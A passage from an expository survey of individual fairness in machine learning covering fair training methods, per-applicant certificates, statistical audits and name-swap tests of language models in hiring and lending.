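The condition on V in Pairwise Fair Representations also makes the encoder a projection, which never increases the ordinary distance between two feature lists, so K is at most 1. Any rule applied to the encoder's output with a slope of at most 1 is therefore fair to everyone under that distance. This guarantee doesn't extend to the judges' links, however. The two university applicants in the example are about 1 apart in the features, because one had coaching and the other didn't, so the guarantee barely limits how differently they can be treated. The penalty in training brings them closer together, but only to some degree.

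A lender with a Mahalanobis metric can do better. The metric's matrix Σ can be written as AᵀA for some matrix A. If the encoder outputs Aφ(x), the Euclidean distance between two representations equals the metric's distance between the two people. People at distance 0 then get identical representations, K is 1, and every rule with a slope of at most 1 is individually fair for anyone who applies, provided the metric is right.

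The regulator still has to check the slope. For a linear rule this takes one calculation, because the slope is the length of the weight vector. The regulator also has to keep the encoder from changing, since if every representation were multiplied by 10, a rule with a slope of 1 could separate applicants' scores as much as a rule with a slope of 10 could before. For a neural network, the largest slope over all possible applicants is much harder to compute, and some later encoders come with proofs that cover only the people close to a given applicant.

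## Enforcing and certifying fairness around each applicant

A neural network can treat every pair of training applicants fairly and still change its decisions abruptly between them, where a new applicant may fall. For each training applicant, some training methods generate similar hypothetical people whom the network treats unfairly, then correct the network's treatment of them. This makes unfair treatment of new applicants rarer but doesn't rule it out for any particular person. A certificate, computed when someone applies, can rule it out by proving that everyone in a defined set of people similar to her would get the same decision.

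### Training against the worst similar variant

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In one American experiment, which Yurochkin and Sun describe, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, automate this kind of test and build it into training.

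Their method, SenSR, uses a Mahalanobis metric that gives no weight to certain sensitive directions, such as gender and the combination of other features that best predicts gender. An expert can name these directions, or an algorithm can learn them from comparable people. Training looks for the rule h that minimises

max over P of the average loss of h on P,

where P is any population that the algorithm can create by moving the training applicants an average squared distance of at most ε. Everyone keeps their recorded outcome when they move, and moves along a sensitive direction are free. Since ε limits only the average, the search can move a few people a long way and leave the rest alone.

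Trying every population is impossible, so the algorithm puts a price λ on distance and looks at one person at a time. Each round has three steps:

1. For each training applicant xᵢ in a batch, with outcome yᵢ, find the variant x that maximises loss(h(x), yᵢ) − λ · d(x, xᵢ)².
2. Raise λ if the average squared distance of these variants exceeds ε, and lower it if the average is below ε.
3. Adjust h to reduce its loss on the variants.

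Suppose a lender's approval probability is 0.1 + 0.4 × score + 0.3 × north, where the credit score runs from 0 to 1 and "north" is 1 for people who live in the north of the city. The metric measures only the difference in scores. A northern applicant with a score of 0.8 repaid her loan. Her approval probability is 0.72, so the rule's loss is 0.28. If λ is 2, her worst variant lives elsewhere and has a score of 0.7, which gives an approval probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.62. Changing her address adds 0.30 to the loss and incurs no penalty. Lowering her score by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.02. Lowering it further would increase the penalty by more than the loss.

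The search always picks an address outside the north for people who repaid and one in the north for people who defaulted. Correcting the rule on these variants can therefore only lower the weight on "north", until it reaches 0 and changing the address makes no difference.

### Penalising the difference in treatment

SenSR looks for variants with a high loss, so its idea of fairness includes accuracy. SenSeI, the later method of Yurochkin and Sun, separates the two. It minimises

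average loss + ρ · R(h),

where R(h) is the largest average difference in treatment between applicants and their variants, if the variants are at an average distance of at most ε. Yurochkin and Sun call R a transport-based regulariser, because it measures what happens when the search transports people to other points at a cost. For each applicant x, the search looks for the variant x′ that maximises

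D(h(x), h(x′)) − λ · d(x, x′).

For the northern applicant with a score of 0.8 and λ = 2, this variant has the same score but lives elsewhere, and the difference in treatment is 0.30. The penalty does not depend on her repayment record. A constant rule has R = 0 however inaccurate it is, and the lender sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness by choosing ρ.

A low R also limits how many people can have a similar counterpart who is treated very differently. If R(h) is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/τ of the population has a possible counterpart within distance ε whose treatment differs from theirs by τ or more. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, at most 10% of people have such a counterpart.

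### When the learned metric is wrong

Yurochkin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss on the training applicants is close to the worst-case loss in the population, for every rule in the family at once. Most terms of the error shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training applicants. One term does not shrink with n:

L · δ_c · D² / √ε.

Here L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, D is the largest distance between two people, and δ_c is the error in the learned metric, which for a Mahalanobis metric is the error in its matrix. If L and D are both 1 and ε is 0.01, a matrix error of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the bound, which makes it nearly useless for a loss between 0 and 1. A small budget leads to a large penalty on distance, here up to 10, and the penalty multiplies any error in the metric. So a lender that compares only very similar people needs an especially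 accurate metric.

The theorem also leads to a guarantee for the trained rule, provided that the family contains a rule with a low worst-case loss, meaning one that is both fair and accurate.

Yurochkin and Sun prove a similar theorem for R, but they take the metric as given, so their bound has no term for errors in the metric. The bound's constants are large. If ε is 0.1 and the largest distance and the largest difference in treatment are both 1, one term alone is 480/√n, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 92 million applicants.

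Both theorems assume that the search finds the true worst case. For a neural network, a search that moves uphill in small steps can stop at a variant that is only locally the worst. So a low measured penalty may mean either that the network is fair or that the search missed a worse variant.

### Fairness that overfits

In one experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to rate words as positive or negative. A fair network would give every personal name the same rating. They tried two sources for the sensitive directions: a list of about 11,000 popular baby names from New York City, only 32 of which appeared in the test, and the 94 test names themselves. They measured the gap in average ratings between Caucasian and African-American names. As a check unrelated to names, they also compared the ratings of "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

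| Training | Accuracy | Gap between names | Gap between cuisines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 4.10 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, test names | 93% | 0.11 | 1.11 |

Using the test names gave the smallest gap between names, but the gap between cuisines was much larger than with the baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting". A definition of similarity that fits the test cases too closely can protect those cases well but protect other people less.

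When Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on toxic comments, they used only a random half of the 50 identity terms for training in each run, but the test also included the other half. Across all 50 terms, consistency was 77.3% for SenSeI and 72.9% for SenSR.

On the census income data, SenSR's predictions stayed the same in 93.4% of cases when only "husband" changed to "wife" or the reverse, although marital status was not one of the sensitive directions. Removing those directions from the data before training gave 86.8%. SenSeI reached 94.5%, but its balanced accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 78.9% for SenSR and 82.9% for ordinary training. Mukherjee and colleagues did better on both measures with a metric learned through EXPLORE.

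### A proof for one person

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) keeps McNamara and colleagues' division of work among a regulator, a credit bureau and a bank. The regulator defines similarity by a logical rule instead of a distance. Two people might count as similar if all their categorical attributes except race are equal and none of their numerical attributes differ by more than α. Such rules can express some judgements that a Mahalanobis metric can't. For example, one rule for law students allows a larger difference between two students' grade averages when both are below 3.4 than when both are above it.

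Under such a rule two people are either similar or not, and fairness means that similar people get the same yes/no decision. The bureau trains its encoder to place similar people close together, again by searching for the worst counterexamples. The certificate then takes two steps:

1. The bureau computes ε, the most that any number in the applicant's representation can change if she is replaced by someone similar.
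2. The bank proves that its decision is the same for every representation whose numbers are all within ε of hers.

If both steps succeed, everyone similar to the applicant gets the same decision as she does, because all their representations lie in the region the bank has checked. The bank doesn't need to see her file or know the similarity rule.

There can be infinitely many similar people, so the bureau cannot try them one by one. It writes the rule and the encoder as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The whole-number unknowns represent a person's categories and which neurons are active. A solver then finds the exact maximum.

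No step depends on who else is in the population. A certificate is just as valid for an applicant whose group was missing from the training data. Only the share of future applicants who will get a certificate is uncertain, and a test set can estimate it.

### Grace and Ida

Grace has an income of 0.6 and debts of 0.3, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and lives in the north of the city. The regulator counts people as similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.05 and so do their debts, wherever they live. A small encoder turns each file into two numbers:

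- z₁ = income − debt + 0.02 × north
- z₂ = debt − 0.2, or 0 if that is negative

Grace's numbers are 0.32 and 0.10. The bank approves anyone for whom z₁ − ½z₂ is at least 0.05, and Grace scores 0.27.

Among the people similar to Grace, z₁ ranges from 0.20 to 0.42 and z₂ from 0.05 to 0.15. The lowest z₁ belongs to someone outside the north with an income of 0.55 and debts of 0.35. Across this group, z₁ and z₂ differ from Grace's own values by at most 0.12, so ε is 0.12. The bank then finds the worst combination within 0.12 of her numbers, which is z₁ = 0.20 and z₂ = 0.22. Its score of 0.09 is still above the cut-off, so Grace gets her certificate.

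Ida's file is the same except that her income is 0.55. She scores 0.22, a comfortable approval. Her ε is also 0.12, but her worst combination is z₁ = 0.15 and z₂ = 0.22, with a score of 0.04, so she gets no certificate. A missing certificate is not evidence of unfairness. Nobody similar to Ida would be rejected, since the lowest score among them is 0.075. The bank's worst combination needs debts of 0.42, far more than anyone in Ida's set has, but the bank has to allow for that combination because it knows only ε.

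### Who gets a certificate

Ruoss and colleagues tested their method on people who were not in the encoder's training data. The table gives results for a demanding rule that ignores differences in certain attributes, such as gender or race, and differences of up to 0.3 standard deviations in every numerical feature. For age in the census income data, 0.3 standard deviations is about four years. A model that does no better than chance has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

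| Data | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 47.5% | 97.6% | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 30.9% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| Violent crime in communities | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 69.2% | 49.8% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
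| Law school | 11.6% | 28.9% | 76.1% | 75.5% |

On the health data, nearly everyone gets a certificate with almost no loss of accuracy. The German credit result is worthless because the model is no better than chance at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, and a model that approves everybody can be certified as fair for everybody. The share of law students who get a certificate is low, partly because Ruoss and colleagues gave fairness little weight when training that model.

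Applicants close to the bank's cut-off can't get a certificate if the rule counts people with slightly different incomes as similar, because similar people on the other side of the cut-off get a different decision. These are the applicants for whom a small difference matters most. A chain of small steps in income connects the richest applicant to the poorest, so every possible applicant could get a certificate only if the model gave them all the same decision. Randomised decisions under the Lipschitz condition avoid this problem because approval probabilities can change gradually along the chain.

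### Photographs

Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether the people in them are alike. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) therefore define similarity using Glow, a generative model that can convert a photograph into a list of numbers and back. They average the lists for faces with pale skin and subtract the average for the other faces. The result is a direction in which they can move a photograph's list to make the skin paler or darker. They count as similar all the variations within a short distance of the original, either way along this direction.

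Exact solvers cannot handle networks of this size, so the method, LASSI, uses randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to a representation many times and returns the most common answer. A larger majority gives a larger safe radius, which is how far the representation can move without changing that answer. A similar procedure for the encoder gives a radius that contains the representations of everyone on the line. The person gets a certificate if the encoder's radius is smaller than the safe radius, for example 0.8 compared with 1.1. Both radii come from random samples, so the certificate holds with a high probability that the user can set.

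Peychev and colleagues used 312 photographs of celebrities to test classifiers that predict whether a person is smiling. LASSI raised the share of cases that could be certified for variations in skin tone from 0.6% under ordinary training to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, apparent age and hair colour could vary together, LASSI certified 86.5%. On a harder task, predicting which of nine age groups a person belonged to in 343 photographs from another dataset, it certified 65.9%, with an accuracy of 41.5%.

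### People outside the set

A certificate covers exactly the people in the defined set, and in the LASSI experiments the certification rate varied greatly with that definition. Computing the skin-tone direction by another established method raised the share of cases certified from 0.6% to 34.0% for ordinary training, and from 12.2% to 90.3% for training with added altered photographs, a simpler method than LASSI. Peychev and colleagues also warn that two faces may look similar to a human observer even though one is not on the other's line, and that the generative model may be unable to produce some similar people.

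Logical rules apply only up to a fixed threshold. If the rule allows incomes to differ by 0.05, Grace's certificate doesn't cover someone whose income differs from hers by 0.06, so it places no limit on how differently the bank may treat that person. The Lipschitz condition would still limit that difference in treatment.

Fairness rules that let only gender or race vary are weaker than they look. Ruoss and colleagues certified 100% of test people under such rules on four datasets, but a lender could achieve the same for everyone by deleting the gender or race column. The certificate proves that a woman would get the same decision if her form said "male" and nothing else changed. But a real man with the same ability to repay may also have a different job title and no career break, and the certificate doesn't cover those differences.

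### Making any model fair with noise

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, use randomised smoothing to make a yes/no model fair to every pair of people. The lender adds noise to an applicant's features many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and uses the share of approvals as the applicant's approval probability. The metric is Mahalanobis with a diagonal matrix, so each feature i has its own weight wᵢ. If the noise on feature i is normal with variance 1/(2π · wᵢ), the approval probabilities satisfy the Lipschitz condition for everyone, whatever the model.

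Suppose a model approves everyone with a credit score of at least 0.55. If the score has weight 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.40. Applicants with scores of 0.54 and 0.56 then get approval probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, so the probabilities differ by 0.02, which is also the distance between the applicants. Scores of 0.2 and 0.9 give probabilities of 0.19 and 0.81. The bell curve for this noise has a peak height of exactly 1, so changing a score by 0.02 can move at most 2% of the noisy copies across the cut-off. With a single feature, adding this noise to the score is the same as drawing the cut-off at random, as Zuo and Khalili propose.

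Every applicant gets a guarantee, but a stricter metric requires more noise. Halving all distances doubles the noise's standard deviation to 0.80. A feature with weight 0 would need infinite noise, which is equivalent to deleting the feature. The lender must also estimate each approval probability from a finite number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, the chance that two applicants' estimated probabilities differ by more than their distance plus one percentage point is below 0.02%.

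On four datasets, smoothed networks were about as accurate as logistic regression or better. On brain recordings of epileptic seizures, the original network was 96.6% accurate and logistic regression 82.2%, and the smoothed network stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original under two of the three kinds of metric. But these accuracies come from always choosing the more likely answer, which restores the cut-off and, as Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge, is incompatible with the fairness guarantee. They also set the metric's weights in proportion to those of a logistic regression on the same data, so any discrimination in the recorded outcomes becomes part of the definition of similarity.

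The paper also suggests working backwards from a model to the strictest metric it satisfies. For a linear rule, that metric multiplies the difference in each feature by the size of the feature's coefficient, then adds up the results. A regulator can then judge whether those weights are reasonable, which may be easier than proposing a metric from scratch.

### Proofs for every input

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) argues that checks around individual inputs are insufficient because individual fairness is a property of the whole model. Any two possible applicants who differ only in protected attributes must get similar outputs. This objection matters to a regulator who has to approve a model before anyone applies. But once Grace has applied, she needs the proof around her own file.

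Proving that a whole model is fair has been difficult. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to verify 25 classifiers, which proved 19 of them unfair and reached no answer for the other six. The paper's own method starts with a network that is provably fair because it has learned almost nothing, such as one that gives everyone the same output, and then preserves that fairness at each training step. To protect the sensitive attributes during training, it uses randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer at random so that no single answer reveals the truth. The guarantee covers every possible new applicant, but only against changes in the sensitive attributes.

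A lender may prefer to repair the network it already has. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) start from people whom a network treats unfairly and adjust it until they can prove that everyone similar to each of them gets the same decision. The proof covers only those sets of similar people, so a new applicant outside them would still need a separate certificate. For everyone else, they measured the improvement instead, and report that the repair removed about 96% of the unfairness on the full datasets and 93% across the whole input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best competing method.

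She also has to trust that the certificate describes the model the bank really uses. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) discusses FairProof, a system that gives each client a personal certificate with a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing else about the model. Since the certificate refers to the client's own data, the bank can't manipulate it by choosing a flattering test set. However, FairProof issues certificates only once the model is in use and guarantees nothing before then.

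Model size limits the exact methods most. The encoders of Ruoss and colleagues had at most 20 hidden neurons in the main experiments, and a certificate took about a second or less on average. With 200 hidden neurons, the exact solver needed 32 seconds per person on the census data and certified 92.6% of people. A faster approximation took about one second and certified 91.4%. In 2025, Zhang and Sun still described verification as struggling to scale to complex networks. Smoothing scales better because it only runs the model many times. LASSI's encoder has hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 neurons, or roughly 28 million weights, not counting the generative model, and one certificate takes up to six seconds. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) proposes a framework for formally certifying the fairness of language models.

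### Asking a language model to be fair

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, put the Lipschitz condition into the instructions for the language model Qwen3-14B. They pair each medical exam question with the one most similar to it, then prompt the model to read both, score every possible answer and give similar scores to similar cases. When a question appears in several pairs and gets conflicting answers, the model reviews it again. On 1,273 questions, accuracy was 84%, up from 68% when the model answered one question at a time.

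This is a large gain in accuracy, but it isn't evidence of fairness to people. The test items are exam questions about invented patients, and Wang and colleagues report only how many answers were right, not whether similar cases received similar scores. Part of the gain may come from the second question, which can serve as a hint, or from the extra review. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, so the prompt guarantees nothing about the next case. If a lender used the method on loan applications, an applicant's result could also depend on whose file the model processed alongside hers.

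## Testing fairness on people outside the training set

After training or repairing a rule, a lender still has to find out how it treats new applicants. Many of the experiments described so far measured fairness with the same definition of similarity used in training, and a few used only training data. A better test uses people left out of the training data and, where possible, judges who did not help build the metric.

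### Counting violations in held-out pairs

An audit of a finished rule could go like this:

1. Before training, set aside 6,000 applicants at random, along with some of the judges.
2. Train the rule, then fix it and the slack γ.
3. Divide the 6,000 applicants at random into 3,000 pairs, so that nobody appears twice.
4. Ask the held-out judges how far apart the two people in each pair are, without showing them the rule's decisions.
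5. Count the pairs whose approval probabilities differ by more than their distance plus γ, and report the share with a confidence interval.

At a hundred pairs a day, the judges need 30 working days to assess 3,000 pairs. Putting each person in only one pair, as Rothblum and Yona do in their matching, keeps the pairs independent. The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume this independence.

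Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 pairs and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With n pairs and no violations, the bound is roughly 3/n. If the auditor instead finds five violations, the estimated rate is 0.17%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.39%.

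Rothblum and Yona's theorem for linear rules requires over a billion applicants for a weaker statement because it covers every rule in the family at once. The audit covers one rule that the lender fixed beforehand. It loses this advantage if the lender sees the result, adjusts the rule and tests it again on the same people. A rule with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean audit. If the lender tried 20 unrelated rules with that violation rate, the chance of at least one clean audit would be about 64%.

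The auditor also learns very little from most random pairs. If the judges put two people at distance 1, no rule can treat them unfairly relative to each other. Suppose only 1% of pairs are similar enough for a violation to be likely. Then only 30 of the pairs behind the clean result are informative. If 9.5% of similar pairs were violations, a sample of 30 would still show none about 5% of the time (0.905^30), so the violation rate among similar pairs could be nearly 10%. A lender could then truthfully report an overall violation rate below 0.1% while treating almost one similar pair in ten unfairly.

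### Looking for similar pairs

The auditor can use the judges' time better by looking for similar pairs first. Suppose the lender has 300,000 files it did not use for training. The auditor divides them at random into 150,000 pairs and uses a formula, such as a learned metric, to pick out the 1% that look similar. The judges then assess those 1,500 pairs and a random 1,500 of the other 148,500. This takes the same 30 days but gives 1,500 informative pairs instead of 30.

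Say they find 45 violations among the similar-looking pairs and three among the others. The rate among similar-looking pairs is 3%, with an interval from about 2.2% to 4.0%. For the whole population, the auditor can't just divide 48 by 3,000, which would give 1.6%. Each of the other pairs stands for 99 pairs like it, so the correct estimate is

(45 + 3 × 99) / 150,000 = 0.23%.

This estimate depends heavily on the three violations among the other pairs, and its interval runs from roughly 0.07% to 0.6%. The random sample of those pairs is still necessary because only it can reveal unfairness between people whom the judges consider similar but the formula misses, such as the borrower who missed three payments while in hospital and one who never missed any.

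The same method works for small groups if the auditor oversamples them and reweights the results. A random sample of 6,000 people contains only about six members of a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants.

### Searching for the worst similar variant

Random pairs show how common unfairness is, but they may not include the person similar to a given applicant whom a rule would treat worst. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, search for such people directly. The auditor takes a sample of people with recorded outcomes and calculates how far a model's error rate could rise if each were replaced by someone similar with the same outcome. The auditor limits the average squared distance between the people and their replacements. A linear program finds the worst replacements, and resampling the data gives a confidence interval for the increase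 in error rate. The auditor needs only the model's outputs, but the method requires a finite number of possible people.

The audit was tested on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, with 70% of the data used for training and 30% for the audit. This was repeated 50 times. Two people counted as similar if they differed only in race or gender. The tolerance was 3.65 percentage points, the midpoint of estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent. An ordinary logistic regression failed the audit. Replacing people with similar ones raised its error rate by 6 points in the worst case, and the lower end of the interval averaged 5 points, which is above the tolerance. The auditor can also see who is affected. In one audit, the model correctly predicted that 50 men over 45 would reoffend, but would have got them wrong if they had been women.

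Methods designed for group fairness often did worse. Reweighting the training data cut the gap between groups in positive predictions from 26 points to 6, but the worst replacements then raised the error rate by 15 points because the new model gave race a large weight. The only model to pass, with an increase of 2 points, was a simpler logistic regression that Xue and colleagues had selected using the same test. In the run they describe in detail, it ignored gender but still used race. A model that passes may therefore still be unfair, within the test's tolerance.

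The test also passes a model when the evidence is inconclusive, since a model fails only if the whole interval lies above the tolerance. A lender could pass by supplying so little data that the interval is very wide. A stricter regulator could require the whole interval to lie below the tolerance.

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to features that can take any value. The method needs the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in each feature, so it suits internal auditors best. It starts from each person in the audit data and takes a fixed number of small steps towards similar people on whom the model does worse. The auditor averages the ratio of the loss after these steps to the loss before them, then subtracts a margin for sampling error. The model fails if the result is above 1.25. This limit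 comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, which says every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

On the census income data, an ordinary neural network scored 3.68 and failed in all ten runs. A network trained for group fairness nearly eliminated the gap in error rates between men and women, but scored 5.71. SenSR, which trains against the worst similar variants, scored 1.02 and passed every time. However, its balanced accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary network.

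With a large enough sample, the test wrongly fails a fair model at most 5% of the time, however many steps the search takes. Maity and colleagues can't give a similar guarantee for unfair models, which may pass if the search stops too early. The test's tolerance is also fairly high. In a simulation with one feature that should not matter, the test passed logistic models with a weight of up to about 1.5 on that feature. If two people differ only by one unit on that feature, such a model can give them probabilities of 50% and 82%, even though they should be treated identically.

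An error in the metric can make the test reject fair models. When Maity and colleagues rotated the direction that the metric ignores by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject fair models that relied strongly on the relevant feature.

### Checking every possible pair

*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) presents a verifier that searches all valid inputs, rather than a sample, for two similar people whom the model treats differently. For linear models, given enough time, it always finds such a pair or proves that none exists. For more complicated models, it may end without doing either. In tests on 24 models trained on four datasets, it proved ten fair, found an unfair pair in another ten, and left four undecided.

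They also ran 50,000 random tests on each of the six German credit models and found no unfairness, although the verifier had found unfair pairs in two of them. These results are compatible because finding no violations in 50,000 tests means the rate is below about 0.006% among inputs like those tested, whereas a single example from the verifier is enough to show unfairness. That example can be unusual. In a model of the census data, the verifier found a 60-year-old man who worked eight hours a week and was predicted to earn more than $50,000, but not when his race was changed from "White" to "Other".

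Verification requires full access to the model. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) extended it to neural networks. The method divides the possible inputs into regions and simplifies the network in each one, which gives either a proof of fairness or a counterexample for a region. Like the certificates for individual applicants, these results don't depend on who applies.

All the conclusions in this table depend on the metric or definition of similarity being right:

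| Audit | Access needed | If the model passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Approval probabilities | Violations are rarer than the reported bound in this population | The auditor has an estimate of how common they are |
| Worst replacements (Xue and colleagues) | Outputs | The data don't show that the increase in error exceeds the tolerance | It probably does exceed the tolerance |
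| Gradient search (Maity and colleagues) | Gradients | The data don't show too high a loss ratio, but the search may have missed worse variants | The average loss ratio is probably too high |
| Verification (John and colleagues) | The full model | No unfair pair exists among valid inputs | At least one exists, though perhaps nobody like it will ever apply |

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

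A rule that gives every applicant the same output passes all four audits, so an auditor should report accuracy next to any fairness result. The auditor should also check both the lender's scores and its decisions.

The nearest-neighbour consistency score, which compares each person's prediction with those of people with similar data, can also miss discrimination. Suppose the data consist of income, scaled from 0 to 1, and gender, recorded as 0 or 1. Any man and woman are then at least 1 apart, while two people of the same gender are at most 1 apart, so with enough men and women in the data, everyone's nearest neighbours share their gender. A rule that approves every man and rejects every woman therefore gets a perfect score. Leaving gender out of the distance fixes this example, but a job title that few women hold could have a similar effect.

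Anonymising data to protect privacy is a more realistic case. In a k-anonymous dataset, everyone's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 other people. Data holders achieve this by replacing exact values with broad categories and deleting unusual records. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) trained models on data anonymised in this way and compared each person's prediction with those of their 100 nearest neighbours. On the census income data, the average difference, weighted by similarity, fell almost to zero once k reached 10, which looks like excellent individual fairness. But the gap between men and women in the share of high earners correctly identified rose from 0.2 without anonymisation to nearly 0.8 at k = 100.

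The score improved because the records had become more alike, and a model has to give identical records the same prediction. The score could not reflect real differences between the people because the data no longer contained them. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against reading such improvements as fairer treatment and recommend examining specific cases. Another of their scores, based on the largest difference in prediction relative to distance, generally got worse as k increased from 2 to 50.

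An auditor who uses the lender's own metric will also miss any errors in it. Suppose a learned metric overstates the distance between applicants with foreign names and everyone else by 0.2. The lender can then lower these applicants' approval probabilities by 20 percentage points and pass every test under that metric. Held-out judges could notice the problem if they don't share the bias. Maity and colleagues took a partial precaution by learning the metric for their test from the test data, but they used the same method as SenSR to learn it, which treats people as similar if they differ only in the features that best predict gender and race. SenSR's good result shows that its training carried over to new people, but not that this method identifies the right people as similar.

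### Matched applications for language models

Employers and lenders can now use a language model to assess applications. Researchers often test such models with pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. This avoids most arguments about the metric, since almost everyone would set the distance between the two applicants at 0.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one, and the model decided whether to call each of them back. The gap in the table is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from their counts of pairs in which only one candidate got a callback.

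| Model | Callback gap | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that the oldest model favoured White names, while every model released since 2024 either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. But the average gap measures group fairness, and the last column is closer to individual fairness. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no gap because 871 decisions in favour of the White name nearly cancel out 904 in favour of the Black name. In all 1,775 pairs, it treated two otherwise identical candidates differently. Gemma has a larger gap but did this less than a third as often.

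Some of those differences may have nothing to do with names, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to prevent this, but it can still happen, and they don't report how often it did.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names from eight groups, and ran every version twice. Two of the models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored candidates from some of the summaries. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the sentence that evaluated the candidate, its scores did not differ significantly between the groups. But with a cut-off of 6 out of 10, changing the name changed the decision in 8.8% of comparisons, compared with 5.6% when the model scored the résumé itself.

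Of the cases in which a new name changed the wording most, between 72% and 88% also changed unusually strongly when the model ran again with the same name. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. An employer could check for this instability by running each application twice without changing the name and sending those whose wording changes strongly to a person.

Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.9 under either of two names. The model satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which defines fairness by comparing approval probabilities, but with independent runs the two answers still differ in 18% of pairs. An auditor therefore has to run each version many times to find out whether the probabilities differ. Reliably distinguishing 0.5 from 0.6 takes nearly 400 runs of each.

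### Tests that find almost nothing

Other recent tests found that names had little effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They also planted disparities in the triage rankings to see what their method could detect. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from no disparity, so it could have missed smaller biases.

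When the models saw the same profile under four different names, they described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without being prompted, and they always ranked the four candidates equally. They did the same when the profiles differed only in something like a hobby. These ties are weak evidence of how the models rank real applicants, so Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the names among profiles of varying quality. In that test, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. This is unfair to individuals too, since the same application does better or worse depending on its place in the list.

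Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also found no group difference that remained significant after correction in 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models. They used several names per group where they could, so that one name's effect would not be mistaken for a group effect, and compared the results with the models' own variation between runs. The same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A lender that changes its model or settings therefore can't rely on an earlier audit.

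### What a changed name leaves out

Comparing applications that differ only in name tests a very small part of individual fairness. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models and found that changing names or other demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions, while trivial changes such as punctuation altered about 5%. Changing the prestige of a source or credential, which name-only comparisons don't test, altered 10.9% of hiring decisions and 22.6% of investment recommendations. Whether that is unfair depends on the similarity metric. For example, a regulator might decide that a degree from a famous university should count for something.

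*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) treats a changed decision as evidence of influence within the model, not of causation in the real world. Changing the name on a man's application doesn't show how the model would treat an equally able woman whose career looks different, and neither does a certificate that lets only gender vary.

To test fairness on people outside the training set, the auditor needs real pairs that people have judged. The audit of 3,000 held-out pairs also works for a language model, because it requires only the model's answers. But if those answers vary from run to run, testing each of the 6,000 applicants 400 times would take 2.4 million runs.

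## Keeping decisions fair as applicants and feedback change

An audit of held-out pairs describes the people who were applying when the auditor drew the sample. The lender then uses its rule for months or years, while the mix of applicants shifts and people complain about decisions. The lender also receives repayment records, but only for the loans it approved.

### The same rule in another city

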